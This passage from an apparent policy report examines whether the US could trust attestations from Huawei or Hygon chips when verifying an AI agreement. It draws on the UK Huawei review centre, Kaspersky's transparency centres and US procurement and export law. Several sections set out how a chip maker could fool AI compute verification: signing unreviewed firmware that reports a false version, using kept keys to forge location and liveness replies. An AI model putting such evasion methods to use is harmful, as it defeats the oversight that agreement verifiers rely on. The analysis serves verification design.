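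A match doesn't show that the code is any good, as the Board pointed out. It also doesn't rule out tampering in the compiler. If the reviewers use a compiler that Huawei supplied, and someone has altered it to insert the two bytes, the builds in Banbury and Shenzhen will both contain them and still match.

### What chips add

A Verifier checking an attestation from a Chinese data centre would face the same problem when it worked out the expected measurement. If it couldn't reproduce the factory's build exactly, it could record the hash of the factory's version after accounting for every difference between the two builds, as the British tried to do. Either way, it would then have to confirm that the approved binary was the one on the chip.

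This last step was easier in Britain, because British operators owned the equipment and installed the software. In a Chinese data centre, an inspector would normally learn the firmware version from the chip's own report, which the firmware fills in. Huawei also signs its firmware, so reviewers could rebuild everything except the signature, but Huawei could sign a second version they had never seen. An inspector would need some way to read the firmware directly from the chip or its storage.

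Source code can't show whether Huawei kept copies of the chips' keys. The circuits are also harder to check than the firmware, because a review centre can't repeat a chip's manufacture as it can easily repeat a software build with the same source code and tools. The British centre ran into this difficulty when US trade restrictions led Huawei to replace American components. The Oversight Board expected the centre to need more hardware specialists to be as confident in the modified products as before, which might limit how many products it could evaluate.

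The job could be easier in some respects for AI chips. A secure processor's firmware is much smaller than a base station's software. An agreement could also require the same version everywhere. In 2019, by contrast, the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Binary equivalence is therefore a realistic demand for the secure processor's firmware, although it would close only one of the gaps.

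### Bad engineering or bad faith

The review could not have ruled out a backdoor in Huawei's equipment because, according to the 2019 report, nobody could be confident that the code under review was the code in the networks. Huawei (2019) nonetheless announced that the report confirmed there were no backdoors. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the defects it had found resulted from Chinese state interference, a view it repeated a year later.

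The NCSC's judgement is still probably right about the defects themselves. A state planning to spy through a base station would want an entry that only it could use. Most of what the centre found was ordinary carelessness, such as default passwords and missing length checks, which hackers from any country could exploit. But a reviewer can't tell from code whether a defect is deliberate, and a missing length check gives an attacker the same access either way.

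Supporters of the British approach can point out that the centre found serious flaws and that Huawei fixed many of them. Huawei kept paying for the centre even though its findings were embarrassing, and the auditors never found that Huawei had compromised the centre's independence. The NCSC also knew the equipment's weaknesses well enough to tell Huawei how to fix them if necessary. The Board said that finding these flaws showed the model was working properly.

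Sceptics can answer that Britain had almost every advantage a Verifier could want. It had security-cleared staff on site for ten years, eventually had the full source code, and could visit Huawei's engineers in China. Huawei also had a strong commercial reason to satisfy a customer it wanted to keep. Even so, the Board never again gave the assurance it had given before 2018. The centre also found it hard to hire staff. It received 359 applications from April to December 2015 and recruited eight people. A treaty would require people with similar skills at many more sites.

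Both sides have a point. The centre was good at finding out whether an outsider could break into Huawei's equipment, but much less able to establish whether Huawei was deceiving its reviewers, which is what the United States would mainly need to know about the maker of an AI chip. The British could also accept some remaining risk, since operators limited who could reach the equipment and could watch their own networks for trouble.

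Huawei has opened other centres, including one in Bonn in 2018, one in Brussels in 2019 and a larger one in Dongguan, China, in 2021. At these centres, customers and independent testers can see demonstrations, read documents and source code, and test products, much as visitors can at the centres of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. None of them appears to have Banbury's unusual combination of a permanent staff working to a programme set by the host country's intelligence service and a board that publishes the results.

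### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government agreed to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts, capped its share of the rest at 35%, and made the centre's continued work a condition. Ministers let Huawei in even though they had already seen two annual reports that offered only limited assurance.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its export rules to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. On 14 July the British government reversed its decision and told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. The official reason, according to the Oversight Board, was that the American rules would make it harder for the NCSC and the centre to give enough assurance about some products.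 Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar components, and years of knowledge about the old designs would become much less useful.

The timing strongly suggests that US sanctions drove the decision. The Board had no input into it, and nothing the centre published between January and July explains the change. Washington and members of the governing Conservative Party also applied political pressure, so the technical reason may not have been the only one. The centre's past findings probably strengthened the technical argument, since Huawei had struggled to manage even the components it already used.

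The sanctions also hampered the review. The centre legally belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2019, so it had trouble obtaining testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. An American Verifier that wanted to examine Huawei's or Hygon's chips would probably need exemptions from US export controls.

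## Kaspersky's transparency centres

Like Huawei, the Moscow-based antivirus company Kaspersky opened its source code to governments that distrusted its home state. It has set up review centres in more than a dozen countries since 2018. Its position resembled that of a Chinese chip maker under an AI agreement, because the United States regarded its home government as an adversary and that government could give it orders. Kaspersky also updates its product far more often than Huawei updates a base station, so its case shows more clearly how long a code review stays useful.

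Antivirus software needs unusual power over a computer. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can read every file. It also regularly downloads new detection rules. If the customer agrees, Kaspersky's software sends suspicious files to the company through a cloud service called the Kaspersky Security Network. Rival products work in much the same way.

### The removal order of 2017

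On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 days and begin removing them after 90 days (CISA, *BOD 17-01*). Manfra (2017), a DHS official, gave Congress three reasons for the order in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept its traffic, and antivirus software had broad access to files. She said that choosing an antivirus product was a decision "ultimately based in trust".

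Kaspersky sued, and the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the government's fears. Russian agents could disguise malicious code as a security update, hold back an update that a customer needed, or copy a file on the pretext that it might be infected. They might not need the company's cooperation, because Russian law requires firms like Kaspersky to install equipment that lets the FSB, the Russian security service, monitor traffic between them and their users.

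In December 2017 Congress went further and banned federal agencies from using anything Kaspersky had developed, even in part. The company argued that this was an unconstitutional punishment without trial. It said Congress could have set an expiry date, or let agencies keep the products if Kaspersky stopped operating in Russia. Judge Tatel (2018), writing for a federal appeals court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, rejected the argument. He wrote that the alternatives either protected federal computers less well or did little to reduce the burden on Kaspersky, and that Congress did not have to wait for provable harm. But the court had to decide only whether the law was a punishment, so its ruling is weak evidence of how dangerous the software was.

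### What Kaspersky opened to outsiders

Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative on 23 October 2017, less than six weeks after the DHS order. Fortune (2017) reported that the company promised an independent review of its source code and planned to open three centres, in the United States, Europe and Asia. The first centre opened in Zurich in 2018.

The centres offer three levels of review, which Kaspersky names after ski runs. The "blue piste" is a general overview, also available remotely. The "red piste" covers the most critical parts of the source code and the "black piste" goes deeper, according to ME News' *Kaspersky introduces new Transparency Center format, opening two more facilities in Europe*. Visitors can read the code but not change it. Kaspersky says they can see the source code of every product that runs on customers' own machines, along with all versions of its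 programs and antivirus databases. They can also rebuild a program and compare it with the public version. Huawei had a lot of trouble with this test, known as binary equivalence, in Britain.

Kaspersky opens its transparency centres to corporate customers and the state agencies responsible for cyber security, but reserves the right to refuse a request on security grounds. It also bars any intelligence or law enforcement agency with a role in offensive hacking. This rule seems to exclude the NSA and also GCHQ, which supervised the Huawei centre, although few other agencies are as good at finding a hidden backdoor.

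Few people have used the offer. Kaspersky's *Scaling Security*, its sustainability report for 2024 and 2025, lists 13 centres and 67 visits in seven years, or fewer than ten visits a year across the network. Reviewers examined Kaspersky's products seven times in 2024 and 2025 combined, whereas the Huawei centre evaluated 42 products in 2019. The initiative cost just over $9.4 million in seven years, while Kaspersky's revenue in 2025 was $836 million.

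Kaspersky also pays outsiders who report flaws, offering up to $100,000 for a critical one. It had paid a total of only $97,770 for 77 reports, all of flaws it describes as minor. This is mildly reassuring about the software's quality, but weak evidence about whether it has backdoors.

The company also moved some of its data processing to Zurich. According to the company, by November 2020 the move covered suspicious files from users in the European Union, the United States, Canada and several Asian countries. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, told Fortune (2018) that an independent organisation would supervise the data and that the system would log every access.

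Outside auditors check some of the company's procedures. One audit follows SOC 2, an American accounting standard for internal controls, and tests whether Kaspersky protects its antivirus databases from unauthorised changes. However, a change demanded by the FSB would count as authorised if Kaspersky's managers approved it. The company also holds a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001, which covers how it handles suspicious files at data centres in Moscow, Beijing, Zurich, Frankfurt and Toronto.

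| Part of the initiative | What outsiders could check | What rested on Kaspersky's word |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether it contains visible flaws and matches the public program | That every customer receives the public program |
| Antivirus databases | The versions Kaspersky shows them | That it shows every version, including any sent to a single customer |
| Swiss data centres | That they exist and follow set procedures | That staff in Russia cannot misuse the data |
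| Audits | Whether controls worked during the audit | That managers would not order an exception |
| Reports on government requests for data | Very little | The figures themselves |

### The Commerce Department's prohibition

None of this persuaded the US government. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to examine Kaspersky's sales to Americans. Commerce demanded documents, met the company and invited it to propose safeguards. In June 2024 Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States. This was the first such prohibition under a presidential order on technology supply chains, according to International Trade Insights.

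The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives the Commerce Department's three grounds for thinking that Russia could use Kaspersky's software to harm the United States. Commerce wrote that it did not matter how well the software caught viruses.

The Commerce Department objected partly because of Russian jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company develops much of its software in Russia, a Russian company owns the rights to that software, and Eugene Kaspersky lives in Russia. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. It offered to change how it ran and staffed its American business, but Commerce replied that employees in Russia would still have technical access to the systems.

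Commerce's next concern was privileged access. Kaspersky said that its staff in Russia could see only aggregate statistics or data that did not identify individuals. Commerce answered that these limits were internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at will and its engineers could bypass by writing weaknesses into the code.

Commerce's remaining ground was Kaspersky's control over updates. The company could send malicious software to chosen customers, or withhold the rules that would protect them from a particular attack. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code. Commerce replied that Kaspersky wouldn't need to send any, because it could tell Russian hackers which computers were running vulnerable programs.

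Commerce concluded that none of the proposed measures would be "completely effective", alone or together. Probably no product from any country would meet that standard. Outsiders can't judge whether Kaspersky's best offer deserved more credit, because Commerce's detailed reasons are in a confidential appendix. The published text does not discuss the transparency centres. It mentions the Swiss servers only as one of several signs of a foreign interest in the sales, which Commerce had to show before it could act.

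The US Commerce Department made Kaspersky stop new sales to Americans on 20 July 2024 and stop sending them updates on 29 September. It still let the company sell them training, consulting and reports on hackers, provided these were purely informational. Americans could read what Kaspersky wrote and check it against other sources, but they could no longer install its code.

Much of this reasoning would apply to Huawei or Hygon. Both are under the jurisdiction of a state that the United States distrusts, and both can sign new firmware. Privileged access is less of a concern because their chips would run in Chinese data centres and handle Chinese data, so the United States would worry more about false reports than about stolen files.

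The alternatives also differ. An American company could replace Kaspersky with another antivirus product in a few weeks, so the government gave up little by refusing a partial safeguard. But if Chinese data centres use Chinese chips, an American Verifier may have no other chips to get evidence from. It might then reasonably accept evidence that reduced the risk of cheating without removing it.

### Kaspersky's reply and the customers who stayed

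Kaspersky has consistently denied helping any government to spy, and after the 2017 order it said that it had no inappropriate ties with any government (Kaspersky, 2017). When it went to court, it complained that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had produced no technical evidence. In its challenge to Congress's ban, it added that DHS officials had testified that there was no conclusive proof that Kaspersky had ever helped anyone breach a government system. DHS lawyers answered that the law allowed action against a "reasonably suspected" risk, whatever the company had done before.

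In October 2017 Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had, some years earlier, copied hacking tools linked to the NSA from a computer in the United States. It said that the software had been looking for malicious code, as intended, and that the company had deleted the files without giving them to anyone. A review of the source code could confirm that the program collects such files, but not what happened to them in Moscow.

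Kaspersky had a fair complaint that nothing it could realistically open to inspection would have changed the outcome. It had a centre in Woburn, Massachusetts, which was still on its February 2023 list but is not on its current one. It cites a study by the testing organisation AV-Comparatives and a partner that ranked it first for transparency among 14 security vendors. But the US government was worried about orders that Russia might give in future, which greater openness about the present product did not address.

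Other governments kept working with the company. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative status update* reports that Malaysia's national cyber security agency agreed to host the centre in Kuala Lumpur. Agencies in Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Thailand took part in the company's training programme. Kaspersky opened centres in Istanbul, Bogotá and Seoul in 2024 and 2025. Kaspersky says it still has about 200,000 corporate customers, and its revenue grew by 4% in 2025.

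None of these countries appears to have announced that it found a Russian backdoor. This is only weak evidence in Kaspersky's favour, because there have been few reviews and Russia would have more reason to attack an American ministry than a Malaysian one. Russia could also target a single customer without putting anything in the code that everyone else receives. Like the United States, Germany lost confidence in Kaspersky. Its cyber security agency advised users to replace the company's antivirus software in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion made an order from Moscow seem more likely, even though the program itself had not changed.

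### Today's review and tomorrow's update

A reviewer in Zurich can approve only the versions that exist on the day of the visit. A customer's computer will go on to install later ones, and it typically decides whether to accept an update $u$ by checking the maker's signature $\sigma$ against the maker's public key $K$:

$$\text{install } u \quad\text{if}\quad \text{Verify}_K(u, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

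The formula doesn't include the version the reviewer approved. A harmful update would pass as easily as a harmless one, because the same company signs both.

In September 2024, as it was leaving the American market, Kaspersky used its update system to remove its antivirus program from many American customers' computers and install another company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the transfer, but some said the new program appeared without their consent. There was no sign of espionage, but a company that can replace its entire product through an update could also replace a small part of it.

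Secure boot on an Ascend chip relies on the same kind of check. Suppose American reviewers spend six months examining version 12 of the firmware and approve it. A week later, Huawei could sign a version 13 that gives false measurements, and the chips would accept it. Version 13 could also report itself as version 12.

The two governments could agree to freeze the firmware at version 12, but then nobody could repair any flaws that researchers found in it. AMD's experience with its secure processors suggests that they would find some. Huawei could also delay repairs to its own advantage, much as Commerce feared that Kaspersky might withhold protection from chosen customers. If Huawei learned of a flaw that let a data centre forge reports, it could delay the fix for months and later blame the forgeries on hackers.

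It would be better to review every update before the chips install it. This is hardly practical for antivirus rules, which may change daily and lose much of their value if they arrive late. Chip firmware changes far less often, and a secure processor's firmware is small enough for a standing team to check each release. The chips could enforce this review by rejecting any update not signed by both Huawei and the Verifier. Huawei could then not change approved firmware alone, at least through the normal update process. But the code that checks for both signatures would have to be in the chip from the start, and the United States would still have to trust that code, as with a jointly signed TPCM allowlist.

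## US laws against buying or using Chinese technology

American law might keep the United States from using a Chinese security chip even if reviewers had approved every line of its firmware. Congress has banned federal agencies from buying several kinds of Chinese technology, and export rules restrict what anyone may send to Huawei or Hygon. These rules were written to protect American networks and slow China's chip industry, not to cover the checking of an AI agreement, so it is often unclear how they would apply to that work.

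| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Part A | Buying systems that depend on Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment | Federal agencies and their suppliers | August 2019 |
| Section 889, Part B | Contracting with companies that use such systems | Federal agencies, and in practice their contractors | August 2020 |
| Section 5949 | Buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC and two memory makers | Federal agencies and their suppliers | December 2027 |
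| Exclusion orders | Buying or keeping products from a named supplier | The agencies in each order and their contractors | Varies by order |
| Entity List | Sending a listed company American goods, software or know-how without a licence | Anyone, in any country | Huawei May 2019, Hygon June 2019 |
| Ascend guidance | Buying, using or servicing chips that probably broke export rules | Anyone, in any country | May 2025 |

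### Section 889 and Huawei equipment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021) puts Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 into government contracts. Part A bars agencies from buying any system or service that uses telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Part B also bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such a system anywhere in its business, so a consultancy with Huawei routers in an overseas office could lose its federal contracts.

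The section does not name Hygon, but the defence secretary can extend it to telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from other companies with ties to the Chinese government. The clause dates from November 2021 and was still in the regulation in March 2026. In June 2026 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed moving it to a new part of the regulation along with other supply-chain bans. Contractors would still have to analyse each ban separately, according to *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

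Whether Section 889 covers an Ascend card depends on whether an AI accelerator is "telecommunications equipment". The clause defines eight terms, including "backhaul" and "roaming", but does not define this phrase. In ordinary usage, it means equipment that carries messages, such as routers and base stations, whereas an accelerator multiplies matrices. The Communications Act, the main American telecoms law, defines it more narrowly, as equipment a carrier uses to provide its services. An Ascend card on its own probably falls outside both meanings.

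A complete Ascend server is a harder case because it has network ports, and a large cluster needs switches. The clause exempts telecommunications equipment that can't route users' traffic or read their data, but a Huawei switch can route traffic and a server can read data. Advanced AI chips also seem to meet the clause's definition of "critical technology", which includes goods that the United States controls for reasons of regional stability. But that matters only if the product is telecommunications equipment. Section 889 is most naturally read as covering Huawei's switches but not its accelerators, though an agency's lawyers might still advise against buying either.

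### Section 5949 and chips from SMIC

Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 restricts products based on who designed, made or supplied their chips, regardless of brand. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not "procure or obtain" electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC or from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The commerce or defence secretary can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government.

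The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposes the detailed rules. The council published it in February and took comments until April, but does not seem to have issued a final version by December. The ban would cover even the smallest purchases. Sellers would have to make a reasonable inquiry and certify that their products contain no banned chips, though they could rely on their own suppliers' certificates without an audit. A contractor that later found a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it. The council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years.

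National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* says the statute did not make clear whether contractors could still use such chips in their own operations. The proposed ban applies only to what contractors supply to the government, so it is narrower than Part B of Section 889.

An Ascend card with SMIC dies would clearly be covered. One with TSMC dies might not be, unless its memory came from CXMT or one of the secretaries had added Huawei to the covered companies. It is unclear which factory makes Hygon's current processors, so a seller might be unable to certify one honestly.

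The rules are stricter for critical systems, which include national security systems. An agency may not buy a product for such a system if the product *uses* another product that contains a banned chip. The council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contains an SMIC chip, the agency can't buy the station, even if the station itself contains no Chinese chips.

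### Exclusion orders

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government exclude a supplier without new legislation. A council of agencies recommends an order, and the secretary of homeland security, the secretary of defence or the director of national intelligence can then issue it. The first public order, against the software company Acronis, took effect in July 2025 and has no end date. It covers contracts involving intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Contractors may not supply Acronis products to those agencies or use them while performing new contracts (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

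The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek came next. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order against the company, dated July 2026, which DHS made public in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on them. DHS argued that Chinese law gives intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure, and that the models might contain malware. The order does not cover national security systems, and private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

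Neither order names Huawei or Hygon. But some orders never appear in the government's public database, and contractors learn of them only from tender documents. If DHS issued an order against Huawei worded like the DeepSeek order, it might even cover an American verification program that used Huawei's attestation code.

The act also gives individual agencies a separate power over their own purchases, which Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* distinguishes from these orders. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used the 2018 act to exclude Claude, an AI product of the American company Anthropic, after a dispute over contractual limits on its use. A divided D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 2026). Since the court deferred to the Pentagon about an American supplier,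 it would probably also defer if the Pentagon excluded a Chinese one.

Since late June 2026, the Pentagon has also been barred from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, reports that the list had 188 names that month, including Huawei and SMIC, and that the ban will extend to purchases through third parties in 2027.

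### The Entity List and the Ascend guidance

The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, but not what they buy from it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei in May 2019 and Hygon a month later. Anyone sending goods, software or technical knowledge covered by US export rules to either company needs a licence, even for ordinary commercial products, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse applications.

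BIS has since tightened both entries. In 2020 it extended Huawei's to cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and in October 2022 it applied a similar rule to Hygon. In September 2025 it extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, so anyone dealing with an unlisted Hygon subsidiary should check whether BIS has renewed it.

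BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on 13 May 2025, restricts the use of Huawei's chips as well as trade with the company. General Prohibition 10 is an old rule that forbids people to buy, store, use, transport or service goods they know were exported illegally. BIS reasons that advanced Chinese AI chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, so sending the design to the factory or the finished chip back probably required a licence. If BIS did not grant that licence, the prohibition applies to the chip.

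The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and applies the same reasoning to any sufficiently powerful AI chip from a company headquartered in China. Hygon's accelerators may therefore be covered, although its server processors are probably too slow at AI calculations. BIS warns that people in any country could face fines and imprisonment, but it promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. As of December 2026, BIS does not seem to have replaced the guidance.

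### Four acts under these rules

An American role in verification could involve buying Chinese chips, running them, believing their reports, or helping their makers.

| Act | Huawei Ascend accelerator | Hygon server processor |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency buys one | Barred without Commerce authorisation, except for technical analysis | Not clearly barred until December 2027, then barred if it contains an SMIC chip |
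| Someone installs it in a US data centre | Barred without Commerce authorisation | Same limits for agencies; not clearly barred for private companies |
| A US inspector relies on a signed message from a chip in China | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |
| US engineers send test software or give technical help | Needs a licence, with narrow exceptions | Needs a licence, with narrower exceptions |

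A US national laboratory might want to dissect an Ascend 910C to prepare for inspections. The promise about technical analysis seems to cover this, but it refers to finding out a chip's "technical capabilities", which is not quite the same as searching for backdoors, so a cautious laboratory would ask BIS first. The laboratory could buy a Hygon processor, or a TCM card from another Chinese maker, without breaking any of the rules that name companies, at least until Section 5949 takes effect. The Entity List would not prevent the purchase, but if American technology in a Hygon processor brought it under the export rules, the laboratory would need a licence to send it back to Hygon for repair.

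Running an Ascend card in an American data centre clearly counts as "use", and the promise about technical analysis would not cover a card that did productive work. The restriction on use applies to private companies too, whereas the procurement laws affect a private data centre mainly if it sells services to the government. Section 5949 lets agencies keep equipment from before December 2027 and buy spare parts for it, but an exclusion order can require them to remove equipment they already have.

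A US inspector could rely on an attestation report from a chip that never leaves China, without buying anything or connecting Chinese hardware to an American network. The Entity List doesn't restrict receiving messages from Huawei. The inspector would also send the chip a nonce, but this is only a random number, so sending it hardly counts as exporting technology.

Section 5949 probably does not cover attestation reports that China owes under an agreement, because purchasing rules normally apply to contracts that the government pays for. Its wording leaves some doubt, however. It forbids agencies to "obtain" electronic services as well as procure them, and the FAR Council defines an electronic service as any service that uses electronic products, which might include an attestation from an SMIC-made chip. The ban would be much more likely to apply if a US agency paid a Chinese cloud company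 to collect the reports.

The rule for critical systems is a more serious problem. A computer that American intelligence officials use to monitor compliance could well be part of a national security system. It would send challenges to Chinese chips and process their responses, so an agency buying it would need to know whether it "uses" those chips, as a ground station uses a drone. The comparison is imperfect because a ground station controls the drone, while the monitoring computer would only query the chips. The Ascend guidance is similarly unclear about whether asking a chip to sign a nonce counts as using it.

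Private contractors working for the inspectors would also have to consider Part B of Section 889, since the reports would probably travel through Huawei switches. Part B exempts services that connect to someone else's network, which should cover a contractor that only receives data. The exemption might not cover a contractor that operated Huawei equipment inside the data centre.

**Sending software or help.** American engineers would normally need a licence to email Huawei a private program for testing its attestation reports. They would also need one to explain to Hygon's engineers, even by telephone, how to repair a flaw in secure boot, if the explanation included non-public technical knowledge. Publishing the program would be easier, because software that anyone can download freely generally falls outside the export rules. Another exception allows some technical exchanges with listed companies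 while developing an international standard, which would help if the two countries agreed on a common report format that way.

Another exception in Huawei's entry, in effect since August 2020, lets Americans tell the company about security flaws in equipment that keeps working networks running. It is doubtful whether this covers accelerators in a data centre, and Hygon's entry has no equivalent. Americans would therefore need a licence to run an arrangement for AI chips like the one at Banbury, where reviewers routinely told Huawei what they had found.

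American engineers who helped to install treaty software on a Chinese training cluster would also have to consider separate guidance that BIS issued in May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes this guidance, which covers Americans who support the training of AI models for companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

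### Waivers and a change in the law

Officials could solve some of these problems without Congress. BIS can license exports and authorise the use of Ascend chips. The temporary Section 889 waivers that agency heads could grant ended by August 2022, but the director of national intelligence can still grant a waiver in the interests of national security. Agencies with a compelling reason could request exceptions to the DeepSeek order within 60 days. The Pentagon has its own waiver process for the ban on military companies (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches Section 805 Website for Defense Industry Guidance*).

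The proposed rule for Section 5949 has the most generous waivers. After consulting other departments, an agency head could grant one for up to two years at a time if no permitted product was available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests. The secretaries of defence, commerce, homeland security and energy, and the director of national intelligence, could also grant waivers to any agency when those interests required it. The rule counts foreign relations as one of these interests, so an AI agreement could qualify. The secretary of state, who would probably negotiate the agreement, could waive the ban only for the State Department. Verification might continue for decades, but the FAR Council describes waivers as a bridge to compliance and "not an indefinite reprieve from it".

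An agreement that the president made alone could not override Section 889 or Section 5949. A ratified treaty could override them only if its terms were precise enough for American courts to apply directly. Otherwise, Congress would have to pass an implementing statute. Such a statute could let a designated agency buy Chinese chips and run them on isolated machines for verification, despite the procurement bans. It should also state that receiving a report from a foreign chip does not count as obtaining a service or using the chip, and give contractors the same protection.

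US export rules already let exporters send equipment and software without a licence to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for its inspections. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for AI inspectors, but it would have to cover Huawei and Hygon explicitly, because the general exceptions don't normally apply to companies on the Entity List. The new exception could also allow inspectors to report flaws to the chips' makers.

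These legal changes would let American officials use the evidence, but would not make it more believable. The bans are weak evidence about the quality of Chinese chips, because Congress and DHS acted mainly over who could give the makers orders, as Commerce did with Kaspersky. The bans on Huawei and SMIC set no technical test that a product could pass to be exempt. Congress and DHS were also worried about spying and sabotage on American networks rather than false reports from chips in China.

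### China's suspicion of American chips

China applies similar reasoning to American chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands that exported AI chips have a way of verifying their location, which a bill introduced in May would require. Nvidia denied the allegation, and a few days later its chief security officer wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would help hackers.

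The regulator does not seem to have published technical evidence or a final finding. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but as with Huawei, an outsider can't confirm from a company's statement that a chip has no hidden function. Location checks, which the United States wants in order to catch smugglers, would make the problem worse, because a Chinese official could reasonably ask what else the same firmware might report.

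China has also restricted purchases of foreign chips. In May 2023, after a security review, the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

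Beijing does not appear to have published this guidance, or to have withdrawn it in 2026. The limits are partial, since private companies kept buying, and Nvidia still supplied about a third of the new accelerators sold in China in the first half of 2026. But they most affect the state-funded sites that an American Verifier might most want to inspect. If an agreement relied on American chips at those sites, Beijing would have to make an exception. It could do so more easily than Washington could, because Chinese officials can change unpublished guidance without a vote, but they could reverse the exception just as easily.

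## Which treaty checks a Chinese-rooted attestation could serve

Even if Congress let American officials rely on reports signed under a Huawei or Hygon root key, the reports would be more useful for some purposes than for others. A forged report is dangerous when someone who gains from it can get the chip's maker to help and no other evidence would expose it.

Most proposed AI agreements involve similar tasks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) organise their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, around locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and ensuring that model tests are authentic.

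| Task | Who gains from a false report | Does the vendor's government gain? | Other ways to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | A state that has moved declared chips to a secret site | Yes | Inspectors count the chips |
| Locating chips | The same state | Yes | Inspectors visit the declared site |
| Ruling out a large training run | A state or company that trains in secret | Usually | Repeating sampled jobs, limiting the links between groups of chips |
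| Identifying a public model | A company that released a stronger model than the one it had tested | Sometimes | Testing the public version |
| Identifying a model in internal use | A ministry or laboratory with a secret model | Often | Intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Testing a secret model | The model's developer | Often | Very little |

### Counting and locating chips

An agreement would probably start with a list of AI chips and their sites. Each chip can identify itself by signing a nonce, and a server can repeat the challenge every few seconds to confirm that the chip is still there. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues call these challenges "liveness pings" and point out that the method works only if nobody has copied the keys. AI chips also break down often, so a missing reply is poor evidence of cheating.

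China could hide undeclared chips without forging attestations, but forging them would let it secretly move declared chips. Suppose Huawei kept copies of the keys in 2,000 declared accelerators. A small server at the declared site could answer every ping while the accelerators worked somewhere else. An inspector who opened the racks and counted would discover this at once. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately, with cameras to confirm afterwards that no chips leave. Chinese attestations might therefore reduce the number of inspections, but they couldn't replace them.

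Location checks have the same weakness. A server sends the chip a challenge and measures the time $t$ until the signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance $d$ to the key that signed the reply is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the key is within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a system of this kind would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

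However, the calculation locates the key, and the chip may be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. A maker that had kept a copy of the key could do so without extracting it. This matters less for the original purpose of location checks, finding American chips smuggled to China. The smuggler benefits from a false location, but the maker answers to a government that wants the true one, whereas an Ascend chip's maker answers to the government that might want to move the chip.

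### Ruling out a large training run

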